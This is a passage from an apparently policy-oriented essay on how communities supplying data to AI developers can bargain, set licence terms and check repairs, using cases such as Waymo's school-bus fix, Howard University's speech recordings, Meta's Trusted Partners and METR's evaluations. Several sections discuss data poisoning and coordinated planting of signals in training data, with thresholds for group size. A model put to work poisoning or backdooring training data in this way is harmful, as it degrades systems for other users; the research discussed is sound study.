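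YouTube couldn't simply copy this method, because likeness detection has to recognise a face in new videos, and for that YouTube's computers need some description of the face. StopNCII's hashes only find copies of a picture the victim already has, so they can't find a new deepfake. They may also miss a heavily edited copy, and they work only on platforms that take part.

YouTube could still keep less data. It needs an identity document to stop impostors from enrolling as somebody else, but once it has confirmed who the person is, it needs only the template to find deepfakes. Developers could also keep less when a repair needs training data. A speech recogniser can't learn a dialect from hashes, because a hash doesn't preserve how a word sounds, so the developer needs the recordings but doesn't need to store the speakers' names with them.

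## Does helping weaken the power to demand something else?

Austin's school district got its buses back after four hours, but Waymo kept the recordings. Contributors usually can't take back data that a developer has copied, and the developer then has less reason to offer anything in return. This matters most to people who want more than a better system, such as compensation or limits on where it operates.

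### What data are worth before and after delivery

In a hypothetical case, a speech company would gain $100,000 by fixing its system for speakers of a dialect. An outside firm would charge the company $60,000 to collect the recordings it needs. A community group already has suitable recordings, which it could prepare at a cost of $10,000.

Before the group delivers anything, the company would pay it up to 60 rather than hire the outside firm. The group gains from any amount over 10. If they split the difference, the company pays 35. The group could also ask for something other than money, such as a promise not to sell the system to the police, as long as keeping the promise would cost the company no more than 60.

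After delivery, the fix is still worth 100 and the outside firm still charges 60, but the company won't pay for recordings it already has.

The most the company will give up beforehand is the smaller of two amounts:

$$\text{ceiling} = \min(v, c)$$

Here v is what the fix is worth to the company and c is what the data would cost elsewhere. The harm to the speakers doesn't appear in the formula, so the ceiling would still be 60 even if the faulty system had cost them 500. Public pressure doesn't necessarily raise the ceiling either. If a regulator threatened to fine the company 200 unless it fixed the fault, the fix would be worth 300, but the company could still get the data elsewhere for 60. Contributors gain bargaining power from such pressure only if their data are hard to replace.

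Some demands would cost a company too much to be won by withholding data. Austin's school district wanted Waymo to stop driving for about eight hours of every school day, which would probably have cost the company far more than recordings of seven buses were worth to it. Refusing to lend the buses probably wouldn't have stopped the cars from driving during those hours, so the district may have given up little by lending them.

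People who negotiate alone have even less bargaining power. If 500 speakers could supply recordings and the company needs only 300, it can replace anyone who asks for more than the others. More generally, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) describe in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* how competition pushes the price of information towards zero because information costs almost nothing to copy.

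Laws that let people delete their data only partly solve this. *Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2021) warns that a company can erase the recordings and keep the model it trained on them. It also mentions a case in which the US Federal Trade Commission made a company delete both its customers' photos and the face recognition models it had trained on them. Contributors can therefore sometimes take back what they supplied, but in that case it required a regulator with legal powers.

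### Fresh data and private tests

A developer that keeps needing help has to keep offering something for it. In the example, the dialect will change and the company will release new models, so the repair will need updating. Suppose the updates are worth 20 a year to the company and would cost 12 a year through the outside firm. The group can then ask for up to 12 every year and stop helping if the company breaks a promise.

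The group might also try to protect itself by delivering its original recordings in batches, but the first batch would provide most of the value. Under the square-root rule used earlier for learning curves, a company that starts with 100 recordings of the dialect and receives 10,000 more in five equal batches would get about 87% of the total improvement from the first. The group should therefore settle its most important demands before delivering that batch.

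Evaluation data can keep their value longer. If the group keeps its test recordings private and runs the tests itself, the company learns its score without getting the examples, and has to return to the group to test each new version. Vincent, Prewitt and Li similarly argue that governments and researchers need information an AI system hasn't seen in order to test its safety. But a company can ignore a test unless its customers or a regulator want to see the result.

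### Strikes, poisoning and helping a competitor

Vincent and colleagues define data leverage as the power people have because technology depends on data they generate. People use it by harming a company's technology or helping its competitors, or by threatening to do either.

In a data strike, people withhold or delete their data. A small strike barely affects a company with billions of users, because its models have plenty of other examples. A strike is more likely to work when a developer is trying to repair a system, because the developer is short of data from the people who would be striking.

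A data strike nearly always hurts the strikers most. If dialect speakers refuse to record, they keep getting bad transcripts. The company suffers only if serving them badly loses it customers, damages its reputation or leads to a fine. A strike is therefore least useful to people the company can safely ignore, who may be the people it has served worst.

Data poisoning means contributing false or misleading data to make a system work badly. A few carefully designed examples can do a lot of damage, but poisoning is deceptive, may be illegal and can hurt other users. Poisoned dialect recordings, for example, would make the system worse for other speakers of the dialect. If the company notices the bad data, it can delete it, and the poisoning then has no more effect than a data strike.

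People can also give their data to a competitor, which Vincent and colleagues call conscious data contribution. They cite a finding that about 20% of a system's users could help a competitor reach around 80% of the best possible performance. This option suits speakers who can switch to another voice assistant. It wouldn't help parents in Austin, because another company's safer robotaxis wouldn't stop Waymos from passing school buses.

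### How large a coordinated group must be

A small group can have a large effect on a model if its members coordinate what they contribute. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, model a group that makes up a fraction α of the people in a dataset. The company trains on the mixture

$$P = \alpha P^* + (1-\alpha)P_0$$

where P* is the data that the group has altered and P₀ is the data that people would ordinarily supply.

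For example, freelancers could all add the same unusual character to their résumés, hoping the platform's model will learn to associate it with a particular skill. The group succeeds when the model assigns that skill to a résumé with the character in it. If the model fits its training data perfectly, then

$$\text{success rate} \ge 1 - \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,\Delta\,\xi$$

Here ξ is how often the signal appears in ordinary data, and Δ, which is at most 1, is how strongly ordinary data point to a different answer. Take the hardest case, where Δ is 1. If one ordinary résumé in 1,000 contains the character, a group making up 1% of the population will succeed at least 90% of the time. If one in 20 contains it, the group needs to be a third of the population to get the same guarantee. (In 2024 Hardt and colleagues corrected the part of their analysis that deals with imperfect models.)

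They tested the theory on almost 30,000 résumés from a platform for freelancers, training a language model more than 2,000 times to identify ten IT skills. When they changed both the text and the skill labels, the planted signal worked nearly every time with fewer than 100 altered résumés. Changing only the text, which is more realistic, required a few hundred altered résumés.

This result is encouraging for small groups, but the researchers altered the résumés themselves, so it doesn't show how hard it would be to organise real freelancers. The experiment also measured control over the model's answers, not whether a company would agree to a demand. Most importantly, the small numbers apply to people who *contribute* coordinated data, so they are little guide to how many people a boycott needs. If 100 freelancers had removed their résumés from the 30,000, the model would hardly have changed.

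Separate groups can also interfere with each other. In experiments on text classification and recommendations, *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) found cases where a group that succeeded nearly 100% of the time alone succeeded only about 25% of the time when a second group acted too. In *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026) point out that real campaigns are usually split among separate groups. They give each group a way to calculate how well it can expect to do when it knows only part of the others' plans.

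### Bargaining through a union or representative body

Vincent, Prewitt and Li want people who produce information to bargain through organisations they trust. These organisations would hold a large pool of data and negotiate how AI companies could use it, what the companies would report back and what they would pay. The proposal is mainly for journalists, researchers and artists, but it also covers communities.

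The biggest obstacle to collective bargaining may be legal, because competition law can treat sellers who agree on terms together as a cartel. Vincent, Prewitt and Li therefore ask regulators to state that this kind of bargaining is allowed. They consider ordinary regulation inadequate on its own, because AI companies have political influence and governments struggle to coordinate. Their position paper doesn't test whether a collective bargaining body could win better terms.

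Unions provide some evidence. After Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, their agreement with the studios said that AI-generated text could not reduce a writer's credit or pay and that studios could not require writers to use AI, according to *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026). The actors' union won rules on consent and payment for digital replicas. However, the writers' agreement did not settle whether studios may train models on writers' scripts, as *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) notes.

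That outcome fits the invented example. The studios already had the old scripts but needed new ones, and the writers could refuse to write them. The writers won protections for future work and left the question of existing copies open. There may have been other reasons, including uncertainty over copyright.

Such agreements are still uncommon. In a European study of unions in service industries, 20% reported a collective agreement that covered AI, and 42% were discussing or negotiating over it. People who have recorded a few hours of speech for a developer are in a weaker position than union members because they don't have a job to walk out of and may not know who the other contributors are.

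### When the developer can use something else

Cheap substitutes weaken contributors' bargaining power even if they aren't as good as the original. If the speech company in the example could generate usable dialect speech for 15, the most it would offer the community group would fall from 60 to 15.

Some substitutes for a group's help already work to a degree, such as dialect speech that software picks out of existing audio, computer-generated conversations, and chatbot testers from outside the targeted group. A developer with these options doesn't have to accept the group's conditions.

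But a speech generator trained on little of a dialect is likely to imitate it badly, and the developer may not notice if the same software also generates the test. Somebody has to test the system with real speakers to find out whether artificial examples have fixed it. Artificial examples should therefore weaken the power people get from supplying training data more than the power they get from helping with tests.

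### Arnstein's ladder

Data can give people bargaining power, but it doesn't give them a say in what the developer does. In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on citizen participation in American urban programmes, published *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*. It ranks eight kinds of participation by how much power people have over the result.

| Level | Rungs, from the bottom up | What participants can do |
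|---|---|---|
| Non-participation | Manipulation, therapy | Attend events designed to win them over or "cure" their attitudes |
| Tokenism | Informing, consultation, placation | Receive information, give opinions and sometimes advise, while others decide |
| Citizen power | Partnership, delegated power, citizen control | Negotiate decisions, make some of them or run the whole programme |

Amsterdam's Participation Council was in the middle of this ladder. City staff removed some variables in response to the council's comments but went ahead with an experiment the council wanted stopped. The activists who labelled posts for Tattle were probably higher, because they helped rewrite the questions and Tattle controlled the product.

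The ladder ranks participation by how much power people have over decisions, not by how much work they do. Someone could record 100 hours of speech for a developer and still be at the bottom if the developer makes every decision. Birhane and colleagues quote Arnstein's warning that participation without a transfer of power lets those in charge "claim that all sides were considered" even when only some sides benefit.

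A larger role in decisions isn't always better for the participant. A person with dysarthria may want accurate dictation and have no wish to help run a speech company. That person can reasonably give recordings without asking for a vote, provided the developer doesn't later present the recordings as approval of everything it does.

Sloane and colleagues, in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, call the misleading use of such involvement "participation-washing". Birhane and colleagues use the term for projects that mislabel their work as participation, carry out participation poorly, or use participants' voices to support aims others have already chosen.

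The problem is much older than AI. In the 1920s, British colonial governments in Africa ruled through local chiefs, which made colonial orders appear to have local consent. American companies brought office workers into technology design in the 1970s and 1980s mainly to improve products and cut costs, and the workers did not necessarily benefit. Scandinavian projects of the same period aimed to give workers more control, partly by helping their unions negotiate over new technology. These projects are a useful precedent for AI repairs because the workers could share their knowledge without giving up the power to bargain.

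### "Your system, in this case, was us"

In September 2017, chain messages spread through Facebook Messenger in Myanmar. Some warned Buddhists that Muslims were about to attack, others warned Muslims about Buddhist nationalists, and both gave the date as 11 September. The army had recently begun the campaign that drove about 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh, so the messages could easily have started more violence.

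In an interview with Vox the following April, Mark Zuckerberg said that Facebook's systems had detected the messages and stopped them. Six Myanmar organisations disagreed in an open letter. They had found the messages themselves and reported them to Facebook, and their warning had taken more than four days to get through. "We believe your system, in this case, was us," they wrote. They criticised Facebook for depending on outside groups without giving them a proper way to report emergencies or working with them on lasting solutions.

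Zuckerberg apologised by email within days and said that Facebook was adding dozens of Burmese-speaking reviewers. The organisations replied publicly that this was nowhere near enough. In August Facebook banned 20 people and organisations in Myanmar, including the head of the army. The ban can't be attributed to the letter alone, since UN investigators, journalists and American senators were also pressing the company.

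Facebook had received the organisations' help and, until they objected, the credit for it, which is close to what critics mean by co-optation. But helping was also what allowed the organisations to contradict Zuckerberg so precisely, because they had written the reports and knew how long Facebook had taken to act. A group that had refused to deal with Facebook would have had a much weaker reply.

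### Meta's Trusted Partners

Meta, Facebook's parent company, has a Trusted Partner programme that gives selected organisations a separate channel for reporting dangerous posts and accounts. The partners supply local knowledge that Meta's staff and software may lack. One partner explained that in their country's conflict, a post telling people to "kiss" somebody meant that they should kill him.

Internews' *Safety at Stake* (2023) is a critical review of the programme by one of its members, a non-profit that supports independent media. In February 2023 the programme had 465 organisations in 122 countries, which together sent about 1,000 reports a month without pay from Meta.

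Some partners got an answer the same day, while others waited months or heard nothing. Internews itself waited 232 days for a reply to a report about incitement against LGBT people, and Meta then decided that the posts didn't break its rules. Since the Russian invasion, partners in Ukraine had usually received replies within 24 to 72 hours. In Ethiopia, where there had also been a war, replies to similar reports regularly took weeks or months.

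Partners also complained about how Meta consulted them. In 2018 some asked for a safer way to report than email and sent a list of what they needed. Meta came back to them only when it had a working prototype. Five years later, a partner who had suggested the tool said they barely used it. Another thought the purpose of consultation meetings was "to make us feel special and keep us quiet".

Meta replied that consultation had shaped the programme and its policies, and that listening to partners did not mean adopting every suggestion. It blamed the pandemic for earlier delays and said it generally expected to deal with reports within one to five days. It also said the review was too small to represent the programme. Internews had heard from 24 partners, about 5% of them, all organisations it already knew. That criticism is fair, though Meta had declined to tell the other partners about the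 review. The evidence shows that serious failures happened, but not how common they were.

Almost all the partners who took part had seen some improvement since 2021. One said most of its reports now got a reply within five days, while about 20% still took weeks or got none. No comparable public review seems to have appeared since 2023. Meta declined to give Internews its average response times, and without them outsiders can't tell whether the improvement continued.

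Other changes since then suggest that Meta may feel less need for outside help. In January 2025 it announced that it was withdrawing from a separate programme that paid organisations to check facts, starting in the United States. *Global fact-checkers soldier on despite funding cuts* (Francisco, 2026) reports that the Mongolian Fact-Checking Center lost its main source of income. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says the company is beginning to use more advanced AI to enforce its rules. Partners' reports will be worth less to Meta if that AI can recognise coded threats in Amharic or Burmese, but otherwise Meta will still need people who understand them.

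Cooperating with a platform has also become politically riskier. In November 2026 the Trump administration published files from USAID, the former American aid agency, as evidence that earlier administrations had "weaponized" it. *USAID files show Biden admin involvement with social media companies* (King, 2026) describes emails asking Facebook to remove threats against a partner agency in Libya and staff on a programme in Sudan. These requests may not have gone through the Trusted Partner channel, but an organisation that reports threats now has to consider that somebody may later publish its emails as evidence of censorship.

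### What contributors gain from staying involved

The best reason to work with a developer is that it can protect people sooner. A Ukrainian group that gets a dangerous post removed in a day has done what a lawsuit or campaign probably couldn't have done in time. One of Meta's partners called the channel "literally a lifeline", though it also described the channel as broken. Full Fact's *How our fact checking work with Meta makes a real-world difference* argues that its work reduces the number of people who see harmful health claims, though Full Fact took part in the programme it was defending.

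Contributors also learn things they can use later. Internews could document a 232-day delay because it had sent the report. Several partners had built relationships with individual Meta employees, who sometimes got a bad decision reversed. But a group that depends on the goodwill of one person at a company may hesitate to criticise the company in public. One partner relied so heavily on a contact that, when they heard about layoffs, they thought of writing to ask Zuckerberg not to fire the man.

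People who help normally keep the right to sue, publish or campaign unless they have signed it away. Repro Uncensored, which documents online censorship, has got dozens of accounts reinstated and still uses legal action and policy campaigns to confront platforms, according to CIVICUS Lens' *Fundamental rights are not optional for technology companies* (2026). Its director discussed a legal case against Meta in the Netherlands in September 2026.

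### Did public pressure fall after the help began?

The cases above show little sign that people criticise the developer less once they start helping. We might expect such a drop in criticism if helping weakened their power to demand other things.

| Who helped | What they did in public afterwards |
|---|---|
| Austin's school district | Repeated its demand that Waymo stop driving during school hours |
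| Myanmar organisations | Contradicted Zuckerberg seven months after reporting the messages, then rejected his first response as inadequate |
| Internews | Complained to Meta privately from 2019 and published its review in 2023 |
| Fact-checkers paid by Meta | Dozens signed an open letter when Meta decided to end the programme |

The Internews case comes closest to supporting the critics. Internews spent four years raising problems directly with Meta before publishing the review. For part of that time it tried to arrange a joint review, which Meta agreed to in 2021 and pulled out of in 2022. The prospect of cooperation may well have delayed public criticism, although Internews might not have had enough evidence to publish much earlier.

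Meta's money may have affected what the fact-checkers asked for more than how forcefully they asked. Columbia Journalism Review describes journalists at The Quint, an Indian news site, worrying about their jobs as the site joined other partners in protesting. In a letter published by Poynter (2025), fact-checkers told Meta that its internal systems alone could not handle their regions, much as the Myanmar organisations had said seven years earlier. But the fact-checkers wanted Meta to continue a programme that paid many of them. They may have believed it was the best protection for users, but they also had a financial reason to ask for it instead of another remedy.

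These few cases can't rule out that helping makes some groups go quiet. Groups that keep quiet to protect a useful relationship leave no public letters or reports to find. Two of the partners Internews interviewed had stopped sending reports. The partners who criticised Meta in the review did so anonymously, partly for their safety and partly to speak freely.

A fall in public pressure wouldn't prove co-optation either, because people also stop complaining once a fault is fixed. In Austin, the bus cameras would help residents tell which had happened. If the district stopped criticising Waymo while the cameras kept recording illegal passes by its cars, residents would have good reason to ask what the district had agreed to.

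## What terms and outside checks keep the collaboration honest?

Once a developer has copied the data, contributors can rarely see how it is used, so they have to agree on limits beforehand and find somebody who can check that the developer keeps to those limits. Some groups start by putting a data steward in charge of the recordings.

### Howard University's recordings

Google and Howard University, a historically Black university in Washington, D.C., announced Project Elevate Black Voices in September 2023. Heldreth (2023) explains in *A partnership with Howard University to improve speech technology for Black voices* that Google was short of recordings of natural African American English because many Black users change how they speak to voice assistants. Researchers have since collected 600 hours of speech from 32 states. They found speakers through events in several cities, where Black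 panellists discussed AI and people could ask about privacy before signing up for three weeks of recording.

Howard University owns the dataset and decides who else may use it. Google funded the project and can use the recordings to improve its products. Howard opened the first version only to researchers at historically Black colleges and universities, and said it would consider other applicants later.

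Because Howard owns the recordings, it can turn away later applicants, but it has less control over Google, whose licence was part of the original deal. The two announcements don't say whether Google could use the recordings in, for example, a transcription tool for police. Black speakers who rely on products from Amazon, Apple or Microsoft also get no benefit from the recordings as long as those companies can't use them.

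Neither announcement gives a rate of pay for speakers, and Google does not appear to have published any gain in accuracy from the recordings. *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers* (2025), a review of the research, found that few studies went back to the community to check a model after training it. Howard could run such a check by keeping some speakers' recordings out of the training data and publishing Google's error rate on them before and after each update.

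### Te Hiku Media's guardianship licence

The 300 hours of te reo Māori that speakers recorded in 2018 went to Te Hiku Media, a charity owned collectively by five iwi (tribes) in the far north of New Zealand. Its *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License*, named after a Māori word for something like guardianship, lets outsiders use its speech tools if their intentions fit Māori customs and values. The licence bars discrimination and surveillance, and contributors keep ownership of their data, according to The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future*.

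Te Hiku's pronunciation app, Rongo, processes recordings on the user's phone and keeps them there unless the user chooses to share them. If the user shares a recording, Te Hiku Media becomes the guardian of both the recording and the scores Te Hiku's model gave it. Te Hiku may use both to improve its speech tools, but only for purposes that fit the licence's values and help to preserve and promote the language. An organisation that sends audio through Papa Reo, the underlying speech service, remains the guardian of that audio and decides whether Te Hiku may learn from it.

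Te Hiku describes the licence as "a work in progress", so Te Hiku can revise the terms to deal with uses nobody foresaw, but an applicant can't be sure in advance whether its purpose will qualify.

In a release about Te Hiku, the New Zealand public broadcaster RNZ (2024) listed four conditions for access to recordings under another of the country's agreements. They ruled out financial gain from the access and any reuse beyond what the parties had agreed. They also called for a review of whether the tools had become better at handling dialect and transcribing names that people no longer use. Stewards elsewhere could copy this review, since most licences control how data is used but don't check whether it helped.

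### NOODL and the price of use

Chijioke Okorie and Melissa Omino designed the Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence (NOODL) for African language datasets. An ordinary open licence gives a researcher in Nairobi and a multinational company the same rights, but the company has far more computing power and money to profit from those rights. NOODL treats the two differently, as *An experiment in equitable data licensing* (Tarkowski, 2026) explains.

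Users in countries that the World Bank doesn't class as high-income can use the data if they credit the source and share adaptations under the same licence. Users in high-income countries must also provide a benefit before using the data. The dataset's provider chooses the benefit, which could be money, computing time, training or a role in building the system. The licence doesn't ban commercial use.

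As of April 2026, only one dataset used the NOODL licence. It contains speech in Dholuo, a Kenyan language with five million speakers, and people who helped create the dataset chose the licence in workshops. So there is almost no evidence yet on whether companies will pay.

Sorting users by country is also crude. Tarkowski points out that China falls outside the benefit requirement, so a large Chinese AI company would owe nothing extra, while a student in London whose family speaks Dholuo would have to meet the requirement. The South African research lab Lelapa AI wrote a variant called Esethu that separates Africa from everywhere else. This solves the problem with China, but it puts a university in Bolivia in the same class as Google.

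Some advocates of open data object that NOODL restricts access to a shared resource. Tarkowski replies that the extra step is deliberate, because it makes users contact the community whose language data they want. That seems reasonable to ask of a developer trying to repair a system, who should be talking to the people it failed anyway.

### How would anyone notice a breach?

Te Hiku keeps some control because outsiders can use its speech service without receiving the recordings behind it, and it can cut off a customer it distrusts. But a surveillance contractor's audio may closely resemble a radio station's, so Te Hiku may not know which customers to cut off.

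Breaches are harder to detect when the company using the data has the files. Google could train a second product on Howard's recordings, and only people inside Google would see the training logs. Tarkowski says that benefit-sharing licences need continued monitoring, but leaves open what a community could do if a company broke NOODL's terms.

Contributors could add a tracer, such as a few recordings of invented words, and later check whether the company's other products recognise them. This resembles the planted signal that Hardt and colleagues tested on résumés. The developer should agree to the tracer, or it might look like data poisoning. A product that recognises the words has probably learned from the recordings, but one that doesn't may still have used them, because a few examples can have no visible effect on a model trained on thousands of hours of other speech.

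A better safeguard is a contract that lets an independent person inspect the developer's records of which data went into which model. Without one, contributors mostly have to rely on leaks.

### Terms for the repair itself

Even if a steward protects its recordings perfectly, the product may keep making the same mistakes, so contributors need terms that cover the repair as well as the data.

Before it asks contributors for anything, the developer should share its diagnosis of the problem, based on checks like those described earlier for missing examples, wrong labels and faulty rules. If it can't explain why more data would help, contributors have a good reason to wait.

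*AfriVoices-KE* (2026), which describes a speech dataset for Kenyan languages, is unusually open about payment. Speakers received 2,000 shillings ($16) for each validated hour of recordings, and transcribers received 5,000 shillings ($38) an hour. The project also paid for work that other projects often leave unpaid. Coordinators for Maasai and Somali earned 700 shillings for each recruit who completed a validated hour, and field staff received allowances for travel, meals and phone data.

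Paying by the validated hour puts some risk on the speaker. If someone needs two hours to produce one usable hour, $16 becomes $8 per hour worked. This matters most for people with speech disabilities, who may need many attempts. A contract can avoid the problem by paying for the session, regardless of how much of the recording is usable.

The most important term is probably a pass mark that both sides set in advance, on a test the developer hasn't seen. Otherwise a developer can announce a "material improvement" after any change, as Waymo did, and nobody outside the company can tell whether the improvement was large enough.

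### A sample agreement for lending school buses

This draft is for a district in the same position as Austin in December 2025. The numbers are suggestions, and a lawyer would have to adapt the wording to state law.

| Term | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| **1. Diagnosis.** Two weeks before the session, the company tells the district in writing what caused each illegal pass it knows of, and how the recordings will help. | The district lends buses to fix a fault that recordings can't fix. |
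| **2. Payment.** The company pays for staff, drivers, fuel and insurance at an agreed hourly rate, whatever the result. | Schools subsidise the company's repair. |
| **3. Use.** The company uses the recordings only to make its cars safer around school buses. It does not sell or share them, and it deletes them after two years. | The recordings end up in an unrelated product. |
| **4. Test.** A tester whom both sides accept runs 300 approaches to stopped school buses. The company does not see the situations beforehand, and its remote staff work as usual. The cars pass if they make no illegal pass. | The company marks its own work, trains on the test or moves the pass mark. |
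| **5. Deadline.** The cars pass the test within 60 days of the session. | The company goes on "reviewing" the data indefinitely. |
| **6. Restricted operation.** Until the cars pass, they carry a human safety driver during school travel hours or avoid streets where buses are stopping. The restriction returns if a bus camera records another illegal pass. | Children bear the risk while the company works on the fix. |
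| **7. Report.** Within 30 days of the test, and after any later change that affects school buses, the company tells the district what it did with the recordings, what it changed and how the cars performed. | The district never learns whether its help mattered. |
| **8. Freedom to act.** The district may publish this agreement, its footage and the test results. It may issue tickets, help regulators and sue. The company may not present the session as the district's approval. | The company gains the district's silence or good name. |
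| **9. Breach.** The company pays a fixed sum for each week it is late with the test or a report. The tester may inspect its records of how it used the recordings. | The district can't detect misuse or prove what it lost. |

The number of approaches matters more than it might seem. If a car illegally passes a fraction p of the stopped buses it meets, its chance of completing n independent approaches without a mistake is

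$$(1-p)^n$$

A car that fails once in 100 approaches would get through a 20-approach demonstration without failing 82% of the time, but it would get through 300 approaches only about 5% of the time. Two cars that each made an approach every two minutes would complete 300 in five hours, not much longer than the session in Austin.

But a tester would learn little about a busy street from 300 near-identical approaches in a parking lot, so the tester should vary the bus, the light, the traffic and the direction the car comes from. Even after a perfect score, the true failure rate could be just under 1%. At that rate, a fleet that met 100 stopped buses a day would make nearly one illegal pass a day.

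The bus cameras therefore have to take over after the test. If the cars were still illegally passing a bus once every two weeks on average, they would have about a 5% chance of getting through a six-week half-term without a violation. So a half-term with no violations would be fairly good evidence that the true rate was lower.

Waymo might well have accepted most of these terms. The diagnosis would have required it to explain the seven or more early passes that it had not linked to its August software. Including its remote staff in the test might have exposed the weakness behind the January pass, although a test of 300 approaches could easily have missed one worker's wrong answer.

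The restriction on driving is the hardest term to win, since Waymo had already refused to halt completely during school travel hours. The draft asks for less than the district did and uses the two alternatives Koopman suggested. If Waymo still refused, the district could sign the other terms and ask a regulator for the restriction. The district would then at least get a test result to support its request.

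### When a regulator can reopen a repair

NHTSA's November query about the school bus fix shows that a regulator can question a remedy after the company has called it complete. Under US vehicle safety law, any interested person can petition the agency for a hearing on whether a manufacturer has met its duty to remedy a defect. If the agency decides that the manufacturer hasn't, it can order specific action. A school district that has footage with known dates would be well placed to petition.

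This protection is slow, since NHTSA opened its query almost a year after Waymo finished installing the fix. A 60-day deadline in a contract would take effect sooner, but a company that missed it would only owe money.

In the United States, no agency routinely checks whether a company has fixed a voice assistant that misunderstands speakers of a dialect. The Federal Trade Commission can act if a company deceives the public, so contributors benefit from getting the company to put its promises in writing and publish them.

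### Taking the data back

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people withdraw their consent at any time, but withdrawal doesn't make earlier use of their data unlawful. A company that trained a model on someone's recordings with valid consent may have to stop using the recordings but not have to rebuild the model. European regulators judge case by case whether a trained model contains personal data. If it does, people could have stronger rights over it.

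Deleting a recording doesn't change a model already trained on it. The surest way to remove the recording's influence is to go back to a version of the model that wasn't trained on it and train again without it. This is very expensive if a large model has to be retrained from scratch, but much cheaper if the developer used the recordings only for fine-tuning, because it can keep the original model and repeat just that last stage. A contract could require the developer to keep the original model free of the recordings and to redo the fine-tuning every year without those of anyone who has withdrawn.

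American regulators have sometimes gone further and ordered companies to delete models. The face recognition case mentioned earlier ended in a 2021 settlement between the FTC and Everalbum. The company had told users its photo app wouldn't apply face recognition unless they turned it on, but it was already on for most of them. In 2023 the FTC required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete face images and the algorithms it had developed from them, after its stores wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters.

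These orders punished companies for deceiving or mistreating people. They wouldn't help someone who understood and agreed to the terms but later changed their mind. Contributors also can't bring an FTC case themselves; they can only file a complaint and hope the agency takes it up.

Deleting a model can also hurt the people who contributed to it. If Google had to delete a recogniser trained on Howard's recordings because Google had also sold it for a forbidden purpose, Black speakers could get the older, worse transcripts again. The steward might do better to demand that Google stop the forbidden sales, and let the repaired product keep running.

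### Europe's rule on data for correcting bias

European law allows some developers to use sensitive data to repair AI systems without asking the people concerned. The AI Act of 2024 let providers of high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, use data on health, ethnicity and similar matters to find and correct bias. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) replaced that provision, Article 10(5), with a wider one, Article 4a. The amending law was published in the Official Journal on 24 July, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), and entered into force on 27 July, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*.

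The new article also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, and providers and users of other AI systems and models. They may process sensitive data only where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias that could damage people's health, safety or rights, or lead to illegal discrimination. They must first establish that other data, including artificial or anonymised data, wouldn't work, and record why. They must also limit reuse, control access, and delete the data when they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

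The European Disability Forum (EDF, 2026) objects that organisations would often decide for themselves whether they met these conditions. It warns of "unpaid data extraction" from disabled people, whose voices or signing could improve a product that somebody else owns. More than 80 children's rights, family and mental health organisations and experts asked lawmakers to exclude children's data from the article.

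There is a good argument against requiring consent. A bank can't tell whether its software unfairly turns down disabled applicants unless it knows which applicants are disabled. If it asks for consent, the people treated worst may be the least willing to give it, and the test would then miss them. This argument is stronger for a one-off check on decisions than for collecting voice recordings to build a better speech product. EDF itself accepts that organisations must find and correct bias.

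Contributors' bargaining power depends largely on whether the organisation already has the data. A company with years of recorded customer calls may be able to use some of them under Article 4a instead of paying people with speech disabilities to make new recordings. But the article doesn't oblige anyone to record their speech, so a company without recordings still has to persuade people to make them.

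Two of the safeguards could also make outside checks harder. A company that processes sensitive data under this rule isn't allowed to give anyone else access to them, so it can't simply pass them to an independent tester. Once it has deleted the data, it can't use them to check whether the bias has returned in the next version. A steward that holds its own evaluation data, with the speakers' consent, could share them with an independent tester and use them to check later versions.

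Enforcement is weaker than the original AI Act provided for. EDF explains that most obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems now start in December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI inside products such as medical devices start in August 2028. The Act originally gave equality bodies the right to ask companies directly for documents. They must now go through the authority that supervises product safety. That authority must act without undue delay, but it may know little about discrimination.

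The data omnibus, a separate proposal that isn't law yet, would amend the GDPR and other laws. netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the member states agreed on a position that would make it easier to train AI on personal data.

### What outside evaluators may publish

An outside check helps affected people only if they can learn the result. Recent arrangements between the AI company Anthropic and outside evaluators show how this can depend on the details of publication rights. These evaluators examine powerful models for severe risks rather than test whether a speech system understands Black speakers, but contributors could borrow some of the terms.

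In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said it had begun giving a team from METR, a non-profit evaluator, access much like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess. The six METR staff can publish, and Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, as Boero (2026) emphasised in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

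The first report under close access showed how much a company can withhold without a veto. METR's evaluators gave their main conclusions freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but readers still can't check the evaluators' reasoning.

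METR did have the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether its findings depended on that material. It used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know where they are taking METR's word.

If a developer can delay a report, people may keep using a faulty product. A test with a fixed scope may also leave out the fault they care about. Using several evaluators would make the result less dependent on one team's judgement.

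Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower publication rights than METR. The terms of an "independent evaluation" can therefore differ considerably even at one company, so contributors should ask to see them.

Contributors can probably get more published than METR did. A company may have good reason to hide how it trains a model, but a competitor would learn very little from the word error rate for Black speakers. The agreement could exempt each group's test results from redaction, allow only short delays in publication, and let the tester disclose every redaction.

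The tester should also be separate from the steward if the developer pays for the steward's project. Howard depends on Google's funding for Elevate Black Voices, and the companies whose products need fixing fund the Speech Accessibility Project. Both may look after recordings well, but a critical test result could strain their relationship with their funders. A developer can still pay for an outside test if it pays in advance and the fee doesn't depend on the result.

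### Can a small group enforce a contract?

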